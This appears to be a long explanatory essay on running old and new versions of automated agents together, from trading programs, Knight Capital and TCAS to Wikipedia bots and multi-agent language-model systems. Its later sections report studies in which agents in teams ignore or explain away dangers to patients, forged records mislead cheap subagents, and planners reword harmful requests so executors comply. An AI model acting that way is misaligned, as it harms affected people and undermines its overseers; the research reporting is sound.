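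Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent *batch auctions* in 2015 to address sniping. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fills them at a single price. In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to withdraw its £10.01 quote. If it were too slow, the fast programs would have to outbid one another, which would push the price up to about £10.05 and leave the market maker with almost no loss.

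Speed would still matter when news arrived just before an interval ended, but a program 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would have an advantage for only one ten-thousandth of each interval. Auctions would not have prevented the 2010 loop, because traders could still have passed the same contracts among themselves hundreds of times a minute. An exchange that switched to auctions when others did not might lose customers who want to trade immediately.

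### Language-model agents among older programs

Much of the public discussion of AI trading agents consists of warnings about what could happen, and the evidence so far comes mostly from simulations. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on a US House committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI agents that trade alike.

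Language-model agents already trade with real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded cryptocurrency with their users' funds for 21 days in February and March 2026. All used the same model, Qwen3-235B, with different settings and instructions. The system called the model 7.5 million times, or about once every 14 minutes for each agent. Agents that make decisions this rarely can't compete in races that last microseconds, and faster programs could easily snipe their waiting orders.

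More capable models may also trade more alike. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 market situations. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and true value, then compared what was left. The remaining trading was more similar in pairs of more capable models. Coming from the same developer made no significant difference, though there were only 21 pairs.

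Agreement limits how far a crowd of agents can cancel out one another's errors. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one agent's remainder, $\rho$ the average correlation between agents and $N$ their number, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second, which sets a floor on the variance. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010. Eight independent models would reduce the variance to 0.0026, but eight models as alike as these would reduce it only to about 0.011. Keeping some older models in use might lower the correlation, although they may trade worse individually.

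Ross and colleagues then put language-model agents into a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random. The true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. With only language models trading, the price's average error was 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model, and 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which placed larger orders when the price was wrong.

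The result reversed when every agent read the same false commentary, which put the true value 25–30% below the correct figure they were also shown. The error grew with the share of language models, reaching five to seven times the baseline when they were the only traders. This failure came from the language models acting alike, since random traders reduced the error. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures how readily they follow instructions. Random traders are also a poor stand-in for older algorithms, some of which would buy when the price fell too low.

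Markets made up only of learning agents can fail even without false news. *Agentic Limit Order Books* (2026) simulated such markets with agents trained by trial and error. The markets were stable, froze or ran out of willing buyers and sellers, depending on the number of agents and the depth of the market.

Wang and Saxena come closer to testing what happens when language models join an existing market. They recorded how three recent models traded a single position, then had hundreds of agents that decided the way those models did trade in a simulated market. Without the agents, a crash the size of the one in 2010 took prices down 9.2%. Adding 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened the same crash to 17.3%.

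The agents could also start a crash. All three models sold their whole position after a single fake headline, and with 400 agents these sales crashed the simulated market in every run. None of the 300 headline runs triggered the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large companies' shares.

Two controls outside the language model removed both effects: an automatic halt that does not wait for the model to answer, and a fixed limit on losses. None of the 15 published designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes such a halt, and none of the seven with public code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. Brokers could impose both controls on every agent that trades through them. Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026, so a rule at one broker could cover many agents whose owners had set no limit.

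## Running old and new versions together

During an upgrade, some of a firm's computers run the new software while others still run the old. With aircraft and web browsers, old and new versions can coexist for years. A new version is *backward compatible* if it works correctly with older ones. An old version is *forward compatible* if it works correctly with newer ones, for example by skipping parts of a message it does not recognise.

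Suppose delivery robots send one another their direction and speed, and a new model also sends the weight of its load. An old robot that ignores items it doesn't recognise still gets the direction and speed right. But if the new model sends speed in metres per second instead of kilometres per hour, the old robot accepts the number as valid and underestimates the speed by a factor of 3.6.

### Choosing a common version

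Two programs can avoid such misreadings by agreeing on a version before they exchange anything else. This is called *version negotiation*:

1. The first program sends a list of the versions it supports, such as 2, 3 and 4.
2. The second compares this with its own list, such as 1, 2 and 3.
3. It picks the newest version on both lists, here version 3, and replies with its choice.
4. Both programs use that version. If the lists have nothing in common, the second program refuses the connection.

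The newest version that both programs support may still be old and unsafe. If one program supports nothing newer than version 2, the pair will agree to use version 2 even if outsiders can break its encryption.

In a *downgrade attack*, someone who controls the network between two up-to-date programs deletes the newer versions from the list of versions they offer each other, so the programs settle on version 2. Even a population of only new programs is at risk, because each one still accepts that old version.

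The programs can guard against this by comparing their original lists once they have a secure connection. But an attacker who can break version 2 quickly enough may be able to forge the comparison too. Dropping version 2 is the surest protection, but the new programs must then refuse every partner that has nothing newer.

### Being liberal in what a program accepts

Internet engineers have long followed the *robustness principle*, "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". An early version appeared in the 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, which warned that programmers might interpret the same text differently. A program that tolerates other programs' small mistakes can work with more of them, and many engineers credit the principle with helping the internet succeed.

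In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue against applying the robustness principle too widely. They agree that programs must survive defects and attacks, but they object to silently accepting faulty messages, because the developer who caused the fault then gets no sign of it. The fault spreads, and eventually every new program has to allow for it.

One example comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A program's opening message to a server can list optional extras in any order, but some widely used servers dropped the connection if the last extra was empty. Developers of other programs had to learn about this bug and make sure their lists never ended with an empty one.

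Thomson and Schinazi describe two stable situations. If most programs reject faulty messages, the developer of a new program discovers a mistake at once and has to fix it. If most programs accept them, faulty new programs work well enough to spread, and other programs have to keep accepting their faulty messages. Thomson and Schinazi recommend strictness, error messages that explain the problem, and regular updates to unclear specifications. A specification can still allow for errors if it states exactly how to handle each kind.

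Strict rules shut some programs out. Thomson and Schinazi accept this as a deliberate step, particularly against unsafe old versions such as SSL 3.0, a predecessor of TLS. They advise developers to find out beforehand which programs a change would exclude, and to give owners time to switch. This assumes that somebody can update the software, which is often untrue of legacy agents. The Internet Architecture Board, which published the document, approved it broadly but not unanimously, because some engineers doubted that it applied in all situations.

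### Knight Capital's missed server

Strictness does not help when a message is valid in both versions but means something different in each. Such a message cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a program called SMARS, which ran on eight servers. SMARS took in customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until each customer's order was filled.

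The fault developed over nine years:

1. SMARS had a function called Power Peg, which a yes-or-no *flag* in an order switched on. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and told Power Peg when to stop. Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer stop.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors, due to start on August 1. The new code reused the Power Peg flag.
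4. From July 27, Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers.

On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept trading after it had filled the customers' orders. Power Peg processed only 212 orders, but it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74.

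In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

### Whether identical servers would have failed

Knight's seven servers with the new code worked correctly, and all eight would have if the eighth had been updated too. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from those seven, which left all eight running the old code. Flagged orders then started Power Peg on the seven as well, and the problem got worse.

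By this test, the failure was a weakness of the old servers and did not need a mixture. But eight old servers had run without this trouble until August 1, because Knight no longer used the flag. The comparison therefore has to include the part of the system that set the flag:

| Part that sets the flag | Servers | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| old | old | works, because nothing sets the flag |
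| new | new | works |
| new | old | trades without stopping |
| old | new | works, but without the new scheme |

On this wider view, mixing old and new versions caused the failure, because the new part of the system sent a flag that the old server interpreted in the old way.

The table also suggests a safe order for an upgrade. A firm should upgrade every program that reads a signal before any program starts sending it. To undo the upgrade, it should stop the signal before removing the new code. Knight removed the new code while flagged orders were still arriving. A new flag would have been safer than a reused one, because an old server would have had no function attached to it.

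### The checks Knight lacked

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have found the missed server and prevented the loss, but Knight had no written procedure that required one. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

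The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders above a preset financial limit. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. The account where the unexplained shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise an alarm.

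An automatic limit would have reduced the loss even if nobody had known that old and new versions were running together. Knight had missed a chance to add one after October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used test data for live quotes. It fixed that system without considering whether others could also send erroneous orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, the first under the market access rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

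### How aircraft coordinate their instructions

Most airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System, as a last resort when air traffic control has failed to keep aircraft apart. It issues automated instructions that pilots usually carry out by hand, although some Airbus autopilots can follow them. Different airlines own the units and upgrade them at different times, so old and new versions must be compatible. If the units on two approaching aircraft both instructed their crews to climb, they could cause the collision they were meant to prevent.

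EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation, explains how the units avoid this:

1. Each unit tracks nearby aircraft through their *transponders*, radios that report altitude, and estimates when each will be closest.
2. If a unit predicts a collision risk, it chooses to send its own aircraft up or down, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. It tells the pilot and sends the other aircraft a restriction, such as "do not pass above".
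3. If the other unit also detects a threat, it chooses the opposite direction.
4. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the one on the aircraft with the higher address gives way. The address is a number that identifies the aircraft.
5. The units repeat their messages at least once a second, and each decides for itself how steeply its aircraft should climb or descend.

The address breaks the kind of tie that can leave two identical cars waiting for each other. The message restricts only the direction, so two units can calculate the danger differently and still give compatible instructions. Often they don't need to coordinate, because only one aircraft receives an instruction. This happened in 80% of cases in EUROCONTROL's monitoring, while both aircraft received one in 16%.

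### The Überlingen collision

On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Learmount reports that they were already descending when TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, issued an instruction to climb. They kept descending, and the controller may have confirmed their decision by repeating his instruction seven seconds later. The Boeing's crew also descended, following their own TCAS instruction.

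The TCAS units had coordinated correctly, instructing one aircraft to climb and the other to descend, but one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller. Both units ran version 7.0, so a version difference was not the cause. The aircraft would have moved apart if both crews had followed TCAS, and if both had followed the controller, the Boeing would probably have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below.

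FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that German investigators found the international rules ambiguous about which instruction had priority, and that national regulators and equipment makers interpreted them differently. The investigators also criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company. Pilots must now follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

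TCAS version 7.0 could reverse its instructions if the first ones stopped working, but it failed to do so when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude, as happens when both descend together. In a similar near-collision over Japan in January 2001, two aircraft with version 6.04a were carrying a total of 677 people. One crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Both swerved at the last moment, injuring 100 people.

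In 2006, Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, estimated how often this weakness would cause a collision in Europe. They multiplied the rate of such encounters per flight hour by the chance that one ends in a collision. With 12.5 million flight hours a year, this gives

$$4.7 \times 10^{-6} \times 4.6 \times 10^{-3} \times 12.5 \times 10^{6} \approx 0.27$$

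collisions a year, or about one every four years. The encounter rate came from only two cases at one airline over 14 months. Its 95% confidence range corresponds to anything from one collision a year to one every 30 years.

### Reversing an instruction that a pilot ignores

Version 7.1 monitors whether its own aircraft is following the instruction. If not, it bases its calculations on the aircraft's actual movement instead of the instructed one. It can also reverse instructions when the two aircraft are within 100 feet of each other. In an encounter like Überlingen, it would tell the descending Boeing to climb and change the Tupolev's instruction to match the descent already under way. It reverses instructions only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first instruction and at least 4 remain before the two aircraft are closest, because pilots need time to respond.

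Zeitlin and colleagues report simulations of old pairs, new pairs and mixed pairs. Their measure is the *risk ratio*, the number of near-collisions with TCAS divided by the number without it. They count a near-collision when aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. "New" here means version 7.0 with the proposed reversal logic:

| Simulated traffic | Crews that follow TCAS | Old and old | Old and new | New and new |
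|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | both | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| United States | only one | 9.7% | 9.4% | 8.1% |
| Europe | both | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Europe | only one | 23.1% | 21.7% | 20.2% |

The mixed pairs were never worse than the old pairs, so an airline could upgrade one aircraft at a time without creating a new danger. Safety depended far more on whether both crews followed their instructions than on which versions their aircraft had.

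Zeitlin and colleagues found no interoperability problems between versions. One reason, according to the US aviation regulator, the FAA, is that when two aircraft with TCAS coordinate, the one with the lower address can reverse the instructions if it has version 7.0 or later. The other can have any version, because even the oldest units are forward compatible and change direction when they receive the reversal message. The address rule may also explain why mixed pairs got only part of the benefit, since the older unit sometimes has the lower address.

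The old logic would have been slightly safer than the upgrade if pilots had followed more than about 99% of instructions. But recordings around Boston showed that most pilots did not respond both promptly and correctly, and that a fairly high share moved the wrong way. With realistic pilot behaviour, the new logic prevented about seven near-collisions for each one it caused that the old logic would have avoided.

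Version 7.1 also changed an instruction that pilots misunderstood. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that they should climb or descend more slowly, but some did the opposite. EUROCONTROL cites 15 such responses in French airspace in 2004 and 2005. The new instruction is "Level off, level off". Levelling off is sometimes more than is necessary, but pilots already know the manoeuvre.

### ACAS X

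TCAS II works from fixed rules that engineers wrote. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table that a computer calculated in advance. The developers gave the computer a statistical model of how aircraft move and penalties for outcomes such as unnecessary alerts and reversals, and it worked out the best instruction for each situation. In flight, the unit estimates the aircraft's positions and speeds about once a second and looks up what to do.

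ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, replaces TCAS II's decision-making but keeps its coordination messages and tie-breaking rule, so older units need no change to work with it. ACAS Xu, a version for drones, can also tell an aircraft to turn left or right. With TCAS II or ACAS Xa, it coordinates only vertical maneuvers, much as two programs use the best version they both support.

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared ACAS Xa with version 7.1 in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS Xa was 16–24% safer when pilots followed their instructions and about 47% safer when one pilot did not. It also issued about 60% fewer instructions. Pilots might trust instructions more if fewer of them were unnecessary, although the simulations did not test this.

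Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS II version 7.1 did slightly better than ACAS Xa when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system. ACAS Xa gave an instruction in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for version 7.1. In the missed cases, the aircraft were converging very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety. The report's criteria covered interoperability with TCAS II, but the overall gains above compare the two systems and do not measure how well a pair performs when each aircraft uses a different one.

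The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, accepted ACAS Xa in November 2022. The European Union (2025) now requires large turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. But in April 2025, some ACAS Xa components still needed regulatory approval, and EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe. At least 25,000 aircraft worldwide had TCAS II, so old and new units will probably operate together for many years after 2026.

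### Upgrading gradually and retiring old versions

A gradual upgrade can expose a problem while it is still small, but only if the old and new versions use the feature that differs. Knight spread its installation over several days, but the flagged orders did not begin until the exchange's scheme started on August 1. By then, the firm believed the upgrade was complete. Sending each server one small flagged test order, with a strict limit on trading, could have revealed the fault. For TCAS, researchers simulated old and new units together before any airline installed the change.

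Retiring a version also means removing code that nobody uses. Power Peg had been idle for nine years, so Knight would have lost little by deleting it. But an old TCAS unit still protects its aircraft. The FAA estimates that TCAS reduces near-collisions by more than 90%, so switching off an old unit before its replacement is ready would be more dangerous than leaving it in use.

Refusing to deal with an old version is safe only when the two sides can avoid each other. A web browser can decline to connect to a server with broken encryption, and the user loses access to a page. Two aircraft on a collision course can't ignore each other, so a new collision-avoidance unit (TCAS) must work with whatever equipment the other aircraft carries. Authorities can exclude old versions only before take-off, by deciding which aircraft may enter their airspace.

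Europe does this without exemptions for individual flights, although an aircraft with an approved unit may fly for a limited time while the unit is not working. Airlines still needed years to comply. The standard for version 7.1 appeared in 2008, and Europe required it on new large aircraft from March 2012 and on all large aircraft from December 2015, more than 13 years after Überlingen. In 2025 the United States still allowed versions 6.04a and 7.0, although it barred 6.04a from the high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation.

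## Old and new agents in software and online platforms

Online platforms are usually more open than aviation, where authorities decide which collision-avoidance units may fly. Programs from many owners can change the same page or file. On Wikipedia, volunteers write bots that follow fixed rules to repair links, undo vandalism and update notices. The site logs every edit.

### Wikipedia bots that undo each other's edits

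In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) counted reverts, which undo an edit by restoring an earlier version of the page, in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the ten years, while the average person reverted other people 3 times. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues interpreted this as conflict between well-meant programs whose owners had no formal way to coordinate.

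Bots on Wikipedia make far more edits than people do, so the difference in their numbers of reverts is less striking than it looks. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that reverts were a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. Most of the disagreement between bots involved those that maintained links between language editions. The researchers believed that this disagreement had ended after 2013, when many editions began to take those links from Wikidata, a central database.

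Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disputed that most reverts between Wikipedia bots were conflict. They collected 561,936 reverts of one bot by another in articles from seven language editions up to 2016, and examined what the bots had been doing. About 94% of the reverts were not reverted in return, and half came more than two months after the original edit.

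Many reverts between Wikipedia bots were maintenance after people renamed articles. An article's old title remains as a *redirect*, a page that sends readers to the current title. If the article is renamed again, the old redirect leads only to a second redirect, so a bot updates it. In 2009, an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on Japan–United States relations, and a bot called Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot pointed the redirect back to its earlier target. This counts as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot, although only the two editors had disagreed. Both bots did the task correctly using the same code, so a uniform population of bots would have left the same log.

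An upgrade can also look like an attack. For years, bots had maintained a list in each Wikipedia article of links to its versions in other languages. Once Wikidata stored these links centrally, a bot called Addbot deleted the old lists from English Wikipedia, undoing 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days in March 2013. Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group had reviewed and approved the job.

Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts by the short explanations bots attach to their edits, and checked samples against the actual changes. Redirects and links between languages made up 95.8% of the reverts, and at most 4% were conflicts. When they counted only repeated reverts within 180 days that no routine task explained, the figure was about 0.5%. Both have worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, so they may be inclined to defend the site, but they published their code and samples for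 others to check.

### When bots did fight

Two Wikipedia bots, Mathbot and FrescoBot, repeatedly undid each other's edits from April 2010 to October 2012. Mathbot kept lists of mathematics articles and wrote each link in a long form that repeated the article's title. FrescoBot shortened such links across Wikipedia every month or two, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the long form. Each bot would have worked without trouble among copies of itself, so the conflict came from running the two together.

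RussBot and Cydebot undid each other's edits after an incomplete change, much as Knight Capital's servers failed after an incomplete upgrade. In August 2009, Wikipedia's editors decided to rename a category of video games. An administrator gave Cydebot the new name but forgot to update the page that RussBot read, so Cydebot moved the articles to the new category, RussBot moved them back, and Cydebot moved them again.

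A bug in one bot caused the most intense case. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but in July 2016 it began to delete parts of the references instead. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, and CyberBot II deleted the same text again. They reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. The bug would have damaged references even without AnomieBOT, but the repeated reverts required both bots. CyberBot II still labelled its edits "Rescuing 1 sources", so a researcher who relied on these labels would have counted the deletions as repairs.

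Wikipedia's editors had already noticed and settled every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found, although the one over Mathbot's links took more than two years. Each approved bot has an operator who must answer complaints, and administrators can block a bot that malfunctions. Those arrangements are harder to reproduce on a platform where agents have no known owner.

### Strong models that delegate to cheaper ones

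A language-model agent often hands parts of its task to other agents. The agent that divides up the work and combines the results is called the *orchestrator*. The others are called *subagents*, and they may run on cheaper or older models. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) mentions a commercial product, Perplexity Computer, that coordinates 19 models.

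Using smaller models for subagents can save a lot of money. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes a search system with three agents, one of which checks the work of the other two. Replacing those two with models less than half the size cut the cost by 41.8% and barely changed performance. However, performance on ordinary searches is weak evidence of how the system would handle false or malicious material.

### Errors passed on as facts

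Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this with two widely used coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They wrote 180 short fictional facts and put a record of each in a file store, alongside forged documents that contradicted it. Every forgery had two flaws that a careful reader could spot: it was older than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had. The agent then had to choose between the true answer and the forged one.

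In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Opus 5 and the cheaper subagent was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra. The table shows how many of the 180 questions each arrangement got wrong because of the forgery:

| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Cheap model alone | Strong model with cheap subagent | Strong model with equal subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
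| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, one false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation did almost no harm when the subagent was as strong as the orchestrator, so the errors came from the cheap model's weakness. Mixing the models was no worse than using the cheap model throughout. But with the five forged documents, the mixed system made 75 errors, while an owner who had tested only Opus 5 would have expected one.

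The paper's title slightly overstates the result, since the mixed system made barely half as many errors as Haiku did alone in that test. The mixed system was about as likely to fail on questions that Haiku had answered correctly alone (41%) as on questions that Haiku had missed (42%). An owner therefore could not have made the system safe by withholding the questions that Haiku had missed.

Delegation also matters only if the strong model would have caught the forgery itself. When Wang and Mannby removed both flaws from another forgery, a notice of correction, Opus 5 accepted it in 175 of 180 cases when working alone and in 173 with a cheap subagent. Codex's strong model accepted the same notice in 172 cases even with the flaws left in. A strong orchestrator therefore does not guarantee safety, whichever subagents it uses.

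The subagents' reports help explain the errors. When Opus 5 opened the five forged documents itself, it always pointed out that their origin was undocumented, but Haiku's reports included this warning in only 96 of 180 cases. Opus 5 gave the forged answer in 54 of the 84 cases without the warning and in 21 of the 96 with it. If every report had included the warning and Opus 5 had reacted to it in the same way, it would still have been wrong about 22% of the time, so the strong model was partly at fault. However, this comparison is only a correlation, and the missing warning did not predict errors in the cases with the single false note.

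Wang and Mannby suspect that delegating leaves an agent without an occasion to check claims. Opus 5 used its tools in an average of 6.3 turns when it read the five-document store itself and 3.2 when it delegated. But they had blocked it from opening the files in the delegation runs, so an orchestrator in ordinary use might have checked more. The attack did not work in a code repository, where a single search was enough to check a claim.

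A strong model can also pass on an error that it would not have made. In a simulated chain, an attacker misled one agent, which then wrote a report for a second. Five strong models each took the second role, and they repeated the first agent's error in 751 of 757 cases (99%). They made no errors when the first agent was honest or when they could see the original record. Because they otherwise had only the report, the 99% rate is weak evidence about their judgement. Earlier messages can also help later agents, as in relay inference, where a strong model's opening message helped a weaker one for the rest of the task.

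Simple precautions helped. In 40 runs of a real product without precautions, the orchestrator gave the forged answer 15 times. Requiring the subagent to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and warning that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1. There were too few runs to show which precaution works better. The orchestrator made no errors when it read the record itself, but this loses some of the savings from delegation.

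### Instructions that another model would refuse

A subagent can also endanger the system by carrying out a harmful instruction. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) tested pairs in which one model planned a task and another executed it. The GPT executor complied with harmful requests in 6.3% of cases when a Claude planner refused them and in 78.6% when Claude passed on steps. It complied in 64.4% when it received a reworded request directly. The planner probably refused the most obviously harmful requests, which may explain part of the difference between the first two rates.

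Gemini, the safest executor on its own, changed the most. It complied with 8.9% of harmful requests that it received directly, but 38.9% when they were reworded as routine work and went through the Claude planner. DeepSeek's compliance rose from 35.6% to 56.7%. The experiment shows that a model's refusals on its own are a poor guide to what it will do as a subagent. It does not establish that weaker models are more obedient, because these models came from different developers and had no clear order of capability.

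A second agent that can refuse harmful requests may add little protection if the first agent rewords them in a way that makes the second more likely to comply. Suppose a planner lets through 20% of harmful requests, and an executor would carry out 10% of harmful requests if a user asked directly. If the planner passed requests on unchanged, and the executor was no more likely to comply with the ones the planner had missed, 2% would succeed. But if the planner's rewording raised the executor's compliance to 80%, 16% would succeed.

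A subagent that sees only one harmless-looking step of a harmful task may be unable to recognise the harm, however capable it is. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) still counts the subagent as fully complying if the result serves the harmful goal. That is a reasonable way to judge the system, but a subagent can fail the test even if it had no reason to refuse.

Wang and Mannby also planted explicit commands addressed to automated readers in some files, and the agents, including the cheap models, resisted them in every arrangement tested. The forgeries that worked looked like ordinary records and contained no instructions.

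### Weaker models in charge

The weaker agent may also be the orchestrator. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave eight orchestrators a choice of four subagents, one of which had a harmful goal. The orchestrators could change files only through a subagent. They were a leading model and a cheaper model from each of four developers, and for three of the developers the cheaper model was also an older version.

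The researchers ran some pairs in more than one agent program, which gave eight comparisons. In all eight, the cheaper orchestrator's runs ended with more harm. In OpenCode, for example, the harm score was 17.9 for GLM-5.2 and 34.3 for the older GLM-4.7. The cheaper models were also slower to change course when new evidence arrived. The two models in a pair also had different subagents available, so the orchestrator may not account for the whole gap.

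Stronger orchestrators also had trouble with harmful subagents. Even when another subagent contradicted the harmful one, the orchestrators followed the harmful one 72% of the time on average. GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 49% of cases and Kimi-K3 in 92%, although Kimi-K3's runs ended with the least harm of any in OpenCode. The average includes teams of identical models as well as mixed teams, so it does not show that mixing models caused the problem.

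Consulting more subagents helped only a little. When an orchestrator consulted all four and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%. The timing of corrections mattered more. The risk spread in 13% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected its decision before acting, compared with 57% when it did so afterwards. An orchestrator should therefore settle disagreements among its subagents before any of them changes a file.

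### Teams of identical agents

Some harm in teams comes from dividing the work rather than from differences between agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The data supplied made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview caught about 59 percentage points fewer cases than those built by a single copy. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

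Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data. When they found a danger to patients, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Whether any agent in the team tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap. Each agent kept to its own part of the job, which is usually what a user wants, but no agent took responsibility for the whole job.

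More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to weigh misinformation against views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Failure to check also explained less of the difference in this task. A model's result alone, or in a team on another task, therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team of its copies will behave.

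Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference when they tested whether agents used only the tools they were allowed to use. Single agents scored 0.91 out of 1, and teams scored 0.64. A mixed team that scored 0.64 might therefore be no worse than a uniform one. The experiment with forged records avoids this problem because it compares a cheap subagent with an equal one and keeps the division of work the same.

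Other comparisons of mixed and uniform teams are harder to interpret. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six mixed teams of three models each. All six coordinated worse than the average of their members' uniform teams, by 3.3 points overall, though most did better on basic tasks. A team can fall below that average and still do better than its weakest member's uniform team. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) had groups of ten small models debate mathematics problems. A group with five copies each of Qwen and Llama got 33.7% of one set right, compared with 58.8% for Qwen alone. An owner who could have used only Qwen would lose a lot by mixing the two, but Llama's weakness might explain the loss.

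Many obvious remedies, including group chats and having agents review one another's work, did not reliably help the teams in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it. In a mixed team, the owner would also have to decide which model should take that role. The most capable model may not be the best choice, since the sepsis teams that did worst without a safety lead consisted entirely of Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study.

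## Interoperability standards and what they leave out

*Interoperability* is the ability of separately built agents to exchange messages and act on them correctly. An owner who builds a team of agents knows which models are in it, but agents with different owners have to learn about one another from their messages, and standards determine what those messages can contain.

An agent would need to know another agent's identity, version, intentions, capabilities and limits to make allowances for it. Standards for roads, warehouses, markets and software each cover some of this.

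### Messages between cars

The main US standard for radio messages between vehicles is J2735, from the engineering society SAE International. *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists the standard's main message types, which include safety messages from cars and from people carrying a device, requests for a green light, and broadcasts of a traffic light's current state and timing.

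A car sends a Basic Safety Message, usually ten times a second, containing its position, speed, heading, size and braking status. The message can also include the state of the indicator lights and a rough prediction of the car's path. To protect privacy, the car identifies itself by a temporary number that changes regularly. In the earlier braking example, the older car could use these messages to detect sooner that the newer one ahead had begun to brake. But until then it would still lack the information that the newer car can brake at 8 m/s², which it needs to choose a safe gap.

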